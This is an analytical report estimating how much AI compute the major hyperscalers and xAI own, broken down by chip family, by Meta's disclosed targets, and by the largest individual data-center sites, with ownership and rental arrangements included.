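Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 makes up 35% to 70% of Anthropic's fleet, which would put Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 between 40% and 80%. The memo is also an estimate by a competitor, OpenAI, which had an interest in how its own capacity compared. But a share of around half or more fits the size of the Project Rainier sites.

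Bedrock has more than 100,000 customers and offers Claude alongside other models, so some of those customers are using Trainium to run Anthropic's models. Amazon is therefore less independent of Anthropic than one might infer from the number of customers.

OpenAI has committed to about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and Anthropic to as much as 5 gigawatts. If both take the full amount, Anthropic will account for about 70% of the combined capacity. Amazon's Trainium programme will still rely heavily on Anthropic, even with OpenAI as a second major customer.

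### Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA

Microsoft unveiled its first Maia chip in November 2023, and analysts treated it as a useful supplement to Nvidia's GPUs, according to *The Fab visualizations*. The Information reported in June 2025 that the next version had been delayed by at least six months, pushing mass production into 2026. Microsoft introduced that chip, the Maia 200, in January 2026 and said it was running in a data center near Des Moines, Iowa, and would be deployed next at a site near Phoenix.

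According to Microsoft's specifications, a Maia 200 performs just over 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 2.5 H100e. Every 100,000 chips would add 250,000 H100e, about 7% of the compute Microsoft owned at the end of 2025. No count has been published, so it is not possible to tell whether Microsoft has reached 100,000.

Meta initially designed its Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) chips for ranking and recommendation, choosing the posts and advertisements each user sees. Meta does this constantly and on an enormous scale, with models that change less than chatbots, so a small, cheap chip built for the purpose can be worthwhile. In March 2026 Meta disclosed that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips. Epoch AI thinks most of them were MTIA 100s and 200s, because the newer MTIA 300 had only just launched.

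Meta's specifications give the MTIA 200 a speed of 354 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.18 H100e. Treating every chip as an MTIA 200 gives a generous estimate:

500,000 × 0.18 ≈ 90,000 H100e

900,000 × 0.18 ≈ 160,000 H100e

That would add 4% to 7% to Meta's 2.31 million H100e. Meta's spending offers a rough check on the number of chips. The $987 million it spent with Broadcom in 2024 would have bought about 430,000 chips at $2,300 each, the estimated price of Google's small v4i. But some of the money may have gone to other products, and MTIA prices are not public.

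Epoch AI's ownership figures omit Maia and MTIA because of their small numbers. It believes that all the chip families it leaves out, including those of Intel and several startups, together make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute. This puts a loose upper limit of about 2 million H100e on their combined compute.

The omission is probably much smaller for Meta and Microsoft. If Meta had 160,000 H100e of MTIA chips at the end of 2025 and Microsoft had 100,000 H100e of Maia chips, counting both would raise the five hyperscalers' share of world compute from 71% to 72%. Counting them could matter more for the order of third and fourth place, since Meta was only about 200,000 H100e behind Amazon, although counting Trainium3 would widen Amazon's lead again. The omission will become harder to justify as Microsoft installs more Maia 200s and Broadcom begins to deliver Meta's 1-gigawatt order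 in 2027.

### Who buys AMD's chips

Companies can buy AMD chips as an alternative to Nvidia's without paying to design their own. Microsoft reportedly pays about $10,000 for an MI300X, AMD's main AI chip of 2024. The MI300X's rated performance is about 1.3 H100e, so Microsoft pays roughly $7,600 per H100e, not much more than Amazon pays per H100e for Trainium2.

Omdia estimates that Meta bought about half of all MI300Xs in 2024, Microsoft about 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI treats the Meta and Microsoft shares as high-end estimates because it would be unusual for two customers to buy 80% of a product. Omdia also named only four large buyers and may have missed sales to others. The general pattern is more certain than the percentages. Amazon and Google considered offering AMD's GPUs in their clouds but decided against it because few customers wanted them.

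Epoch AI assumes that Meta took between 30% and 60% of the AMD chips available to these customers in 2025. It estimates that Meta had about 470,000 H100e of AMD chips at the end of that year. If Meta's 2025 share was 30%, Epoch AI's estimate of Meta's total compute would be too high by about 75,000 H100e, or 3%.

The 2024 split will be a poor guide to 2026. Oracle planned to install 50,000 MI450X chips by the third quarter of 2026, and 30,000 MI355Xs at an unspecified time. Even if each chip were equivalent to only 2.5 H100e, like a GB200, they would add 200,000 H100e, about twice Oracle's estimated AMD holdings at the end of 2025. In February 2026 AMD announced that it would supply Meta with up to 6 gigawatts of GPUs, with shipments of the first gigawatt due to start in the second half of the year. At the GB200's efficiency, 1 gigawatt is about 1.2 million H100e, more than double Meta's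 AMD fleet. OpenAI also has an agreement with AMD, and whoever buys those chips could become another of AMD's largest customers.

### The five fleets by chip family

The table shows owned compute at the end of 2025 in millions of H100e. The AMD figures for Microsoft and Oracle are Meta's holdings scaled by Omdia's split, and the Nvidia figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are approximate remainders.

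| Owner | Nvidia | Own design | AMD | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.2 | 3.7 (TPU) | – | – |
| Microsoft | 3.2 | – | 0.28 | Maia |
| Amazon | 1.4 | 0.92 (Trainium2), 0.04–0.2 (older chips) | – | Trainium3 |
| Meta | 1.84 | – | 0.47 | MTIA |
| Oracle | 1.0 | – | 0.09 | – |

How much a firm relies on Nvidia depends on the unit of measurement. The next table assumes that Nvidia chips in these fleets average 1.6 H100e each and provide 945 H100e per megawatt, both based on the mix that Epoch AI uses for OpenAI. It assumes that AMD chips average 1.5 H100e each and provide the same H100e per megawatt as Nvidia's. Google's row uses 4 million TPUs, and Amazon's includes only Trainium2.

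| Owner | Non-Nvidia share by count | By H100e | By IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 84% | 76% | 74% |
| Amazon | 62% | 40% | 45% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta with 500,000 MTIA 200s | 41% | 23% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Oracle | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The choice of unit hardly matters for Microsoft and Oracle, because AMD's chips are similar in size to Nvidia's. For Meta, half a million MTIA chips would double the non-Nvidia share by count but add only three percentage points by H100e or power. (The power figure doubles the chip's rated 90 watts to allow for the rest of the server.)

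Amazon's result changes the most. Most of its chips are its own, but most of its computing power comes from Nvidia. Including a million older chips would raise the share of Amazon's own chips to 73% by count but only 44% by H100e. Their share by cost is even lower. At $4,000 per chip, the Trainium2 fleet cost about $5.6 billion, or about 17% of the total, compared with roughly $27 billion for Amazon's Nvidia GPUs at an average of $31,000 each.

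## What has Meta said about its chips, and do the figures hold up?

Meta has published more about its chips than the other hyperscalers, so its figures are a good test of outside estimates. Its plans for 2025 fit Epoch AI's estimate for the end of that year well. The apparent match for the end of 2024 is less convincing, because Meta's figure probably covers more kinds of chip than the estimate does. Meta has confirmed its chip counts for individual clusters, but does not appear to have confirmed that it met either of its two targets for the whole fleet.

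| Date of statement | What Meta announced | Kind of figure | Confirmed later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | research cluster of 16,000 A100s | count | yes, March 2024 |
| January 2024 | 350,000 H100s and almost 600,000 H100e in all by the end of 2024 | target | only loosely, in a 2025 slide |
| March 2024 | two clusters of 24,576 H100s each | count | yes, September 2025 |
| Late 2024 | cluster of over 100,000 H100s | count | yes, as 129,000, September 2025 |
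| January 2025 | over 1.3 million GPUs by the end of 2025, about 1 GW added | target | no |
| July 2025 | Prometheus, 1 GW, online in 2026 | power target | first phase complete, October 2026 |
| July 2025 | Hyperion, up to 5 GW | power target | under construction |

### The training clusters

Meta trained the models that rank posts and recommend videos on early AI clusters that linked about 4,000 GPUs. A typical job then used only 128 of them, according to Meta (2025). Meta's 2022 research cluster, which it used to develop its first Llama language models, was four times as large. At 0.32 H100e per A100, that cluster equals about 5,000 H100e, or 0.2% of what Meta owned at the end of 2025.

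In late 2023 Meta built two clusters with 24,576 H100s in each. Meta (2024) explains that they used different networking technologies so that engineers could compare the two at scale. Meta sized each cluster to use all the power in one data-center building, which it puts in the "low 10s of megawatts". The usual conversion agrees:

24,576 H100s × 1,450 W ≈ 36 MW

For the next cluster, Meta emptied five data-center buildings that had been running its ordinary services and installed "a single AI cluster with 129k H100 GPUs". That is about 26,000 per building, close to the size of the earlier clusters. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025) summarises a talk in which Meta's network engineers described building a cluster of over 100,000 GPUs for Llama 4. This is probably the same cluster. Meta hasn't made clear whether the new cluster absorbed the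 two older ones, so adding up all three might count some chips twice.

A cluster's size is also a poor guide to the size of a training run. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025, on 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, or about a quarter of the 129,000.

Meta has since disclosed both the chip count and the power of a newer cluster, so analysts' method of estimating chip counts from power can be tested directly. *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) cites a Meta paper describing 83,000 GB200 GPUs across five buildings of 30 megawatts each, or 150 megawatts in total. Epoch AI assumes 2,090 watts of IT power per GB200, at which 150 megawatts would support only about 72,000 GPUs, 14% fewer than Meta has. Meta's power figure may leave out some networking equipment, but a 14% error is small compared with the other uncertainties in power-based estimates.

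### The target for 2024

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on Instagram that the company would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, and "almost 600,000 H100s equivalents of compute" including its other GPUs, The Next Platform reported. In March, Meta said it was "aiming" for both figures.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 829,000 H100e of Nvidia and AMD chips at the end of 2024, 38% above Zuckerberg's target. Even the bottom of the estimate's 90% interval, 658,000, is higher than the target. The Nvidia chips alone come to 603,000 H100e, which is very close to the target, but Zuckerberg's total covered all of Meta's GPUs.

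Could Meta have meant Nvidia chips alone? The 350,000 H100s leave about 250,000 H100e for everything else. If the rest were all A100s, Meta would have needed an enormous number of them:

250,000 H100e ÷ 0.32 ≈ 780,000 A100s

That is more than four fifths of the A100s that Nvidia probably sold to all customers in 2022. The figures are much easier to explain if Meta included AMD's chips. Epoch AI estimates those at 220,000 H100e, which would bring the total to 570,000, and about 90,000 A100s would make up the rest.

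So either Meta comfortably beat its target or Epoch AI's total for 2024 is too high. The only later evidence is an August 2025 slide in *AI Infra at Meta* (Bland, 2025), which put the company's Nvidia GPUs alone at "over 600K H100 equivalents". If that figure was new, it would support the first explanation, though it would also include up to eight months of purchases made after the end of 2024. But the slide cites the March 2024 post, so Bland may have been restating the old target.

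The target for H100s agrees better with the estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI gives the target as 340,000 and treats it as purchases during 2024, which would have been about 12.5% of the 2.7 million Hoppers sold. Meta's wording describes a year-end total, however, and it already had at least 49,000 H100s at the start of the year:

(350,000 − 49,000) ÷ 2.7 million ≈ 11%

Analysts' estimates also imply a share of about 11%. Even if Epoch AI's total for 2024 is too high by the full 230,000 H100e, correcting it would lower the estimate for the end of 2025 by about 10%, leaving it within the published interval.

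### 1.3 million GPUs or 2.3 million H100e?

In January 2025 Zuckerberg wrote on Facebook that Meta would end the year with more than 1.3 million GPUs and bring roughly 1 gigawatt of computing power online, according to Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Says Meta to Spend Up to $65B on AI* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that Meta had the equivalent of 2.31 million H100s at the end of that year (90% interval 1.87 to 2.84 million).

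Both totals can be right, depending on the mix of chips. If all 1.3 million GPUs were H100s, they would equal 1.3 million H100e. If they were all GB200s, they would equal 3.3 million. A fleet split about evenly between the two reaches Epoch AI's figure:

1.3 million × (0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 2.53) ≈ 2.3 million H100e

Meta's real fleet is more varied, with AMD chips and older Nvidia ones. Converting the estimate back into a count, with averages of 1.6 H100e for Nvidia's chips and 1.5 for AMD's, gives:

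1.84 million ÷ 1.6 + 0.47 million ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.46 million GPUs

This is consistent with "more than 1.3 million", but only if Meta was counting every GPU it had received. About 74% of its chips were running, or about 1.1 million GPUs, so Meta would have missed the target if Zuckerberg meant only GPUs in service.

Meta's power target can also be checked, and the chips to count for this are those already running. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's operational compute rose from 562,000 H100e to 1.72 million in 2025, an increase of 1.16 million. The new chips would draw about 1.2 gigawatts at 945 H100e per megawatt, which assumes a mix of Hoppers and Blackwells, or just under 1 gigawatt at the GB200's 1,210 H100e per megawatt. Both results are close to what Zuckerberg planned.

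Meta's spending also makes it likely that it met its targets. It planned to invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, and spent $72 billion. Still, the evidence is a comparison of a plan with an estimate, and Meta's actual fleet could differ from both.

### Prometheus

Meta now describes its largest sites mainly in gigawatts. In July 2025 Zuckerberg named two of them, Prometheus in Ohio and Hyperion in Louisiana (ITPro, *Meta working on a 5GW data center to supercharge AI infrastructure*).

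Prometheus is running, and Meta is still expanding it. In October 2026, *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) announced that the first phase was complete and that the site had "hundreds of thousands of GPUs". Meta used that phase to train its Muse models. At a rate of one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes. Meta reports that its pretraining runs still did more than 85% of their potential useful work.

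Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates, largely from satellite images and permits, that the site had 419,000 H100e in January 2026 and 536,000 at the end of August, when it drew 471 megawatts of IT power. For the August figure, Epoch AI used infrared drone footage of six large tents that house some of the chips. Four had warm roof vents, and the gas plant next door was running at about 69% of capacity. At 2.53 H100e per chip, 536,000 H100e is about 212,000 GPUs, which only just fits Meta's "hundreds of thousands". Epoch AI expected new gas turbines to raise the total to 770,000 H100e by the end of November.

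Meta's less precise statements about Prometheus are of little use for counting chips. In February, Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) described a finished 1-gigawatt site connecting "tens of thousands of GPUs". Even if that meant 99,000 GPUs, dividing the site's power among them would give each about 10,000 watts, roughly five times what a GB200 needs.

By contrast, the October post's figure of about 1 million GPUs at full scale seems too high for a 1-gigawatt site. Epoch AI projects that Prometheus will have 1.16 million H100e and use 1,022 megawatts in 2028, which is about 460,000 GPUs of the current generation. A million GB200s would need about 2.1 gigawatts. Meta may plan to expand Prometheus well beyond 1 gigawatt, or it may be including chips at other sites when it refers to "distributed GPUs". Until Meta explains the figure, Epoch AI's lower projection is safer to use for a 1-gigawatt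 site.

In January 2026, Prometheus had 419,000 H100e, about a quarter of Meta's estimated operational compute, so counting only the famous sites would miss most of what Meta runs.

### Hyperion

Hyperion has no working AI chips yet. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated in late November 2026, reports that three of the site's nine main buildings were complete in September and that crews were still installing their cooling equipment. Epoch AI projects 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2028 and 5.2 million a year later, which is more than Google's fleet at the end of 2025. The 5.2 million figure depends on gas plants opening on schedule and on future chips delivering more than twice as much compute per megawatt as those at Prometheus.

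Meta's "5 gigawatts" for its Louisiana data center is a long-term maximum. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 2.1 gigawatts of IT power at the end of 2029, and cooling and other overheads can explain only part of the gap. In July 2026 Meta raised its budget for the site from $10 billion to $50 billion (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*), which is $10 billion per gigawatt if spread over all 5 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates a total capital cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the budget must leave out most of the chips or cover only part of the planned capacity.

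Meta announced in October 2025 that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% of a joint venture developing the Hyperion site. Meta kept 20% and leases the buildings from the venture. Epoch AI lists Meta as the owner and user of the chips. On that basis, all of the site's compute belongs in Meta's total, even though outside investors own most of the property. The same distinction between owning chips and owning buildings applies on a smaller scale at Prometheus, where some of the buildings Meta uses belong to the data-center companies QTS and Vantage.

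Meta's agreements with AMD and Broadcom cover up to 7 gigawatts of chips combined, which could more than fill these two sites. Prometheus runs on Nvidia GPUs, so the AMD and Broadcom chips would have to go mostly to Hyperion and Meta's other data centers. Hyperion could not hold all of them even at its full 5 gigawatts. The 7 gigawatts is a maximum, and adding it to the capacity of the sites would count the same future compute twice.

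### The capacity that Meta rents

Meta also rents chips from other companies. Epoch AI lists four large deals reported in 2025:

| Supplier | Reported value | Length | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $20 billion (unconfirmed) | unknown | $3.3 billion if six years |
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion | to the end of 2031 | about $2.3 billion |
| Google | $10 billion | six years | about $1.7 billion |
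| Nebius | $3 billion | five years | about $0.6 billion |

Together they are worth $7 billion to $8 billion a year. At the $1.34 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI uses for Meta's contracts, that would pay for 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, more than a quarter of what Meta owned at the end of 2025.

Very little of this capacity was available by then. CoreWeave's chief executive said that Meta's capacity would come online in 2026, and CoreWeave's accounts suggest a slow start. In the first quarter of 2026, 65% of its $2 billion in revenue came from two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. No other customer accounted for more than 10%, so Meta was paying at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the contract's eventual rate. Epoch AI's median estimate for all of Meta's rented compute at the end of 2025 is 91,000 H100e, with a 25% chance that Meta was renting none.

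The list of deals is probably incomplete. Meta disclosed that it signed $40 billion of cloud contracts in October 2025 alone, but the CoreWeave and Oracle deals, which the press reported in late September, total only $34 billion. Meta signed another contract with CoreWeave in April 2026. According to its accounts, its non-cancelable commitments of all kinds at the end of 2025 came to about $30 billion for 2026 and fell to about $20 billion a year by 2029. Its commitments to rent computing at that date must be lower, because those totals include many things besides cloud computing.

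Chips that Meta rents from others count toward their owners' totals, so Meta's 2.31 million H100e will increasingly understate the compute it can use unless it rents out a similar amount of its own capacity. Epoch AI thinks Meta may have started to do so in 2026.

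## How large are the biggest single clusters, and who controls them?

The largest AI cluster at a single site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which had about 1.5 million H100e in late November 2026. xAI owns the chips and rents some of them out. Oracle owns the chips at the second-largest site, in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI uses them. Amazon's site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, is the third largest. At the end of 2025, no hyperscaler had more than about a quarter of its compute at its largest site.

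### What counts as one cluster

A flagship cluster is the largest group of AI chips that a company owns at one site. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center, even if they aren't networked, when they are close together (usually within 10 kilometres) and share a chip owner or a facility operator. Engineers often use "cluster" more narrowly to mean chips that can work together on one job, even if they are at different sites.

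How a cluster is defined can change the ranking. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the company's Fairwater data centers in those two places as directly connected parts of an "AI superfactory", although they are roughly 700 miles apart (SiliconANGLE, 2025). They would rank second if counted as one cluster, with 1.2 million H100e in total, but the larger one ranks fifth on its own.

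Abilene, too, may soon reasonably count as either one data center or two. Lockwood reports that OpenAI and Oracle backed out of six further buildings planned there, and that Microsoft agreed to lease them from the developer, Crusoe. The campus would then have two chip owners but one developer.

Outsiders can check a single site in ways that they can't check a company's whole fleet. Satellite images show cooling equipment and generators, permits describe the power supply, and companies often disclose a site's power or chip count. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Epoch AI's estimate of Meta's whole fleet has a narrower 90% interval, a factor of about 1.2 either way, but that interval depends on assumptions about who bought Nvidia's chips, which nobody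 outside the companies can observe. Site estimates are also much more certain when the number and type of chips are known, as they are for most of Colossus.

### The largest sites in November 2026

| Site | Chips | H100e | IT power | Chip owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | about 580,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | xAI | xAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | about 403,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |
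| New Carlisle (Project Rainier), Indiana | about 1.05 million Trainium2, probably 100,000 Trainium3 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus, Ohio | about 300,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 770,000 | 676 MW | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | about 300,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 769,000 | 636 MW | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | about 180,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 446,000 | 369 MW | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft |
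| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 230,000 Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | 276,000 | 340 MW | xAI | Anthropic |

The compute and power figures come from Epoch AI. Most of the Blackwell counts are rough conversions at 2.53 H100e per GPU. The first five sites are the largest that Epoch AI tracks, but the last two are only examples. The Lake Mariner site, for instance, has 293,000 H100e of TPUs for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

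New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by compute, because Trainium2 does less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. All seven sites are in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's compute.

The largest site's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The world's total AI compute has grown at about the same pace, so the largest site's share has hardly changed. Colossus 1 had about 2.5% of the total at the end of 2024, and New Carlisle had 2.4% a year later.

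### Colossus 1 and 2

xAI began converting a former Electrolux building in Memphis in April 2024 and had 100,000 Hopper GPUs running there by early September, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. By February 2025 it had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, and in July it added 30,000 GB200s:

150,000 + 50,000 + 30,000 × 2.53 ≈ 276,000 H100e

The site's usable capacity then fell. In autumn 2025, satellite images showed that xAI had removed some of its chillers and had not yet connected a new substation. Epoch AI estimates that only 209,000 H100e could run until November, a drop that a count of delivered GPUs would not show.

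The best evidence on Colossus 2 is the S-1, the registration statement SpaceX filed before its stock market listing. It gives the chips and power of each batch, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite images to date the batches.

| Running by | GPUs added | Power stated in the S-1 | Site total, H100e | Site IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 278,000 | 239 MW |
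| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 MW | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| November 2026 | – | – | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |

The S-1's figures work out to 1,900 to 2,000 watts per GPU. Epoch AI interprets this as server power alone and adds about 14% for other IT equipment. The June date is less certain than the chip count because SpaceX had described that batch in May as its next phase of expansion. Epoch AI inferred that the batch was running from the site's capacity to cool about 850 megawatts and generate about 900.

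Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. The extra 300 megawatts probably came online over several months, before Epoch AI updated its figure. In late 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, so xAI has built it roughly on the expected schedule.

SpaceX reported a "nameplate" capacity of 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March 2026. Its reported capacity was 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Epoch AI put the IT power of the two sites at 830 megawatts in April and 1,286 megawatts from June. SpaceX's figures are 20% and 32% higher, which would be normal if they include cooling and other facility loads. Part of the September gap may also be growth that happened by then but that Epoch AI recorded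 in November.

### What xAI owns in total

The two Memphis sites hold nearly all of xAI's own chips. In its S-1, SpaceX attributes about 1.0 gigawatt to them, the same as its company-wide figure for March. xAI therefore owned about 1.4 million H100e of running chips in mid-2026 and about 1.75 million in late November.

Nvidia's accounts offer a check on the mid-2026 figure, if the unnamed company that Nvidia moved into its Hyperscale category is SpaceX. Its purchases in the two years to January 2026 come to about 1.1 million H100e, and at $50,000 per GB200 the $5.2 billion it spent in the next quarter adds about 260,000:

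200,000 + 910,000 + 260,000 ≈ 1.37 million H100e

This almost exactly matches Epoch AI's estimate of what was running in June. The prices are rough, so the match is partly luck, but it makes Gene Munster's identification of SpaceX more credible.

### From owner to landlord

Until 2026 xAI was the only specialist developer that owned most of the chips it used. At the end of 2025 it rented about 61,000 H100e by Epoch AI's median estimate, roughly a tenth of what it used. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, and in June it signed a second large contract, with Google.

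Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and supporting equipment. That is a high price:

$920 million ÷ (110,000 GPUs × 730 hours) ≈ $11.50 per GPU-hour

In SemiAnalysis's surveys of August 2025, even a GB300 rented for $3.96 an hour, about a third as much. Epoch AI estimates that the first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 cost $9.1 billion, including the building and power equipment. Google's rent would cover that in ten months, before electricity and other running costs.

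Google presumably accepted the price because it needed the capacity quickly. According to The Next Web, it described the deal as bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. If the GPUs are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, or 6% of what Google owned at the end of 2025.

The full term is worth about $30 billion, but much less is guaranteed. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, either party can end the contract on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. If one of them gave notice at the start of 2027, Google would have paid $5.5 billion, the full fee for about six months. Google could also withdraw or take fewer chips if SpaceX missed the 30 September delivery date by more than a month.

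These clauses affect who controls the chips as well as how much customers pay. Anthropic's agreements have the same 90-day notice period, according to the S-1 passage quoted by Willison (2026), so SpaceX could take back most of the compute it rents out within a few months and use it for its own Grok models. Elon Musk has the final say over such decisions. He held 84.3% of the company's votes before the listing, according to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026).

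xAI probably has less than 60% of the 1.75 million H100e left for its own use. Google, Anthropic and a smaller tenant, Reflection AI, have agreed to pay SpaceX a total of $2.32 billion a month. At Google's price per H100e, that would rent about 700,000 H100e, or 40% of the 1.75 million. The rented share is probably higher, because the older Hoppers at Colossus 1 should cost less per H100e.

Renting out compute is already a large part of SpaceX's AI business. SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, overtaking revenue from its Starlink satellite service (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Three months of Anthropic's rent at the full rate would make up about half of that AI revenue.

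### Oracle and OpenAI at Abilene

Abilene has eight buildings, each with about 50,400 GPUs and 103 megawatts of IT power. The total of about 403,000 GPUs is close to the 400,000 GB200s that the Financial Times reported in 2025. Epoch AI estimates, however, that three quarters of Abilene's GPUs are the newer GB300s.

The reported price of $40 billion still doesn't match other estimates. It is about twice what that many GPUs should cost, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of the whole site, including buildings, power and cooling, at only $31.2 billion.

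A planned expansion could explain much of the difference. With the six buildings that OpenAI and Oracle later gave up, Abilene would have had 14 buildings and about 706,000 GPUs. At $50,000 each, the GPUs would have cost $35 billion. If the $40 billion covered the expanded site, the newspaper's price and chip count referred to different phases of the project.

Oracle has filled the site two buildings at a time since late 2025. The site had 255,000 H100e at the end of that year, 509,000 in May 2026 and 764,000 in September. On 10 September Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, to its customer. Epoch AI assumes, based on how long an earlier building took to finish, that the last two opened around 1 November. Oracle has given no date for them, so the site's total of 1.02 million H100e is less certain than the September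 figure.

The newer data also explain why Abilene's ratio of 864 H100e per megawatt in March 2026 looked so low for a Blackwell site. Epoch AI now dates the same amount of compute to May and gives the site 412 megawatts of IT power instead of 590:

509,000 ÷ 412 ≈ 1,235 H100e per megawatt

The 590 megawatts was probably facility power. Epoch AI's previous figure for IT power was 421 megawatts, and multiplying that by its usual factor of 1.4 for cooling and losses gives 589. Anyone who used the old ratio of compute to power to estimate the compute at another Blackwell site would have underestimated it by about 30%.

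At OpenAI's Abilene site, Crusoe and Blue Owl own the property and Oracle owns the chips. SoftBank is due to own the hardware instead at two of OpenAI's other planned sites, according to Epoch AI.

### Amazon's Project Rainier

Project Rainier is larger than the Indiana site often called by that name. Albergotti (2025) reports in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Claude was running on 1 million Trainium2 chips at Rainier data centers in three states in October 2025. That month, the head of Amazon's cloud division said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana.

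The Indiana site, in New Carlisle, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. That was half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the site grew to 686,000 H100e in March 2026 and 818,000 in October.

The site's two newest buildings, from October, probably contain Trainium3 chips, although Epoch AI lists the site's chips as Trainium2. By Epoch AI's figures, the two buildings add 132,000 H100e and only 127 megawatts, or about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, compared with 750 for Trainium2. Epoch AI assumes a ratio close to 1,040 for a later phase that it expects to use Trainium3. At 1.27 H100e per chip, the two buildings would hold about 100,000 Trainium3 chips.

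Opening dates are harder to establish at New Carlisle than at Colossus because Amazon cools the site with outside air, so it has no rows of chillers to count from above. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete, and it allowed four more months for the newest two buildings. It projects 1.75 million H100e at the site in early 2028.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

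Microsoft has spread its largest clusters over several regions, partly to get enough power. The data-center company QTS built the Atlanta site. Microsoft leases the site and owns the chips in it. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site had 388,000 H100 equivalents from October 2025 and 769,000 from June 2026. OpenAI probably uses much of this capacity for training, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published a breakdown of its use.

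The Wisconsin site opened in April 2026 with 446,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that it will reach 4.5 million H100e and 2,263 megawatts in 2028, making it the largest planned AI data center, by power, that the group tracks. Most of that compute would come from nine buildings in an early stage of construction. Epoch AI assumes they will provide almost 2,400 H100e per megawatt, twice as much as today's Blackwell sites, so the forecast depends on future chips as well as construction.

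### From the largest site to the whole fleet

The table compares each owner's largest known site with everything it owned at the end of 2025.

| Owner | Largest site | Site, H100e | Owner's total, H100e | Site's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 554,000 | 50% |
| Oracle | Abilene | 255,000 | about 1 million | 25% |
| Amazon | New Carlisle | 471,000 | about 2.5 million | 19% |
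| Meta | Prometheus (January 2026) | 419,000 | 2.31 million | 18% |
| Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 | about 3.5 million | 11% |
| Google | – | under 769,000 | 4.98 million | under 15% |

Google's figure is an upper limit because none of its sites was among the five largest in November 2026, so its largest tracked site must have been smaller than Fairwater Atlanta even then. Epoch AI mostly tracks data centers that opened in 2024 or later, so it could have missed an older Google site.

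If three quarters of each hyperscaler's fleet was running, each company's largest site would have held about a third of Oracle's running compute, a quarter of Amazon's and of Meta's, and 15% of Microsoft's. xAI's 50% share looks high by comparison because its total covers mostly running chips.

At the end of 2025, xAI owned twice as much compute as its largest site held, Amazon about five times as much, and Microsoft nine times as much. These ratios vary too widely for a single multiplier to estimate a company's total compute from its largest site. The five named sites together held 1.8 million H100e, only 9% of the world's total.

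The relationship also changes quickly. xAI and Oracle had the smallest flagships of the five named owners at the end of 2025, but the two largest eleven months later. Google, which owned the most compute in 2025, then had no site in the top five.

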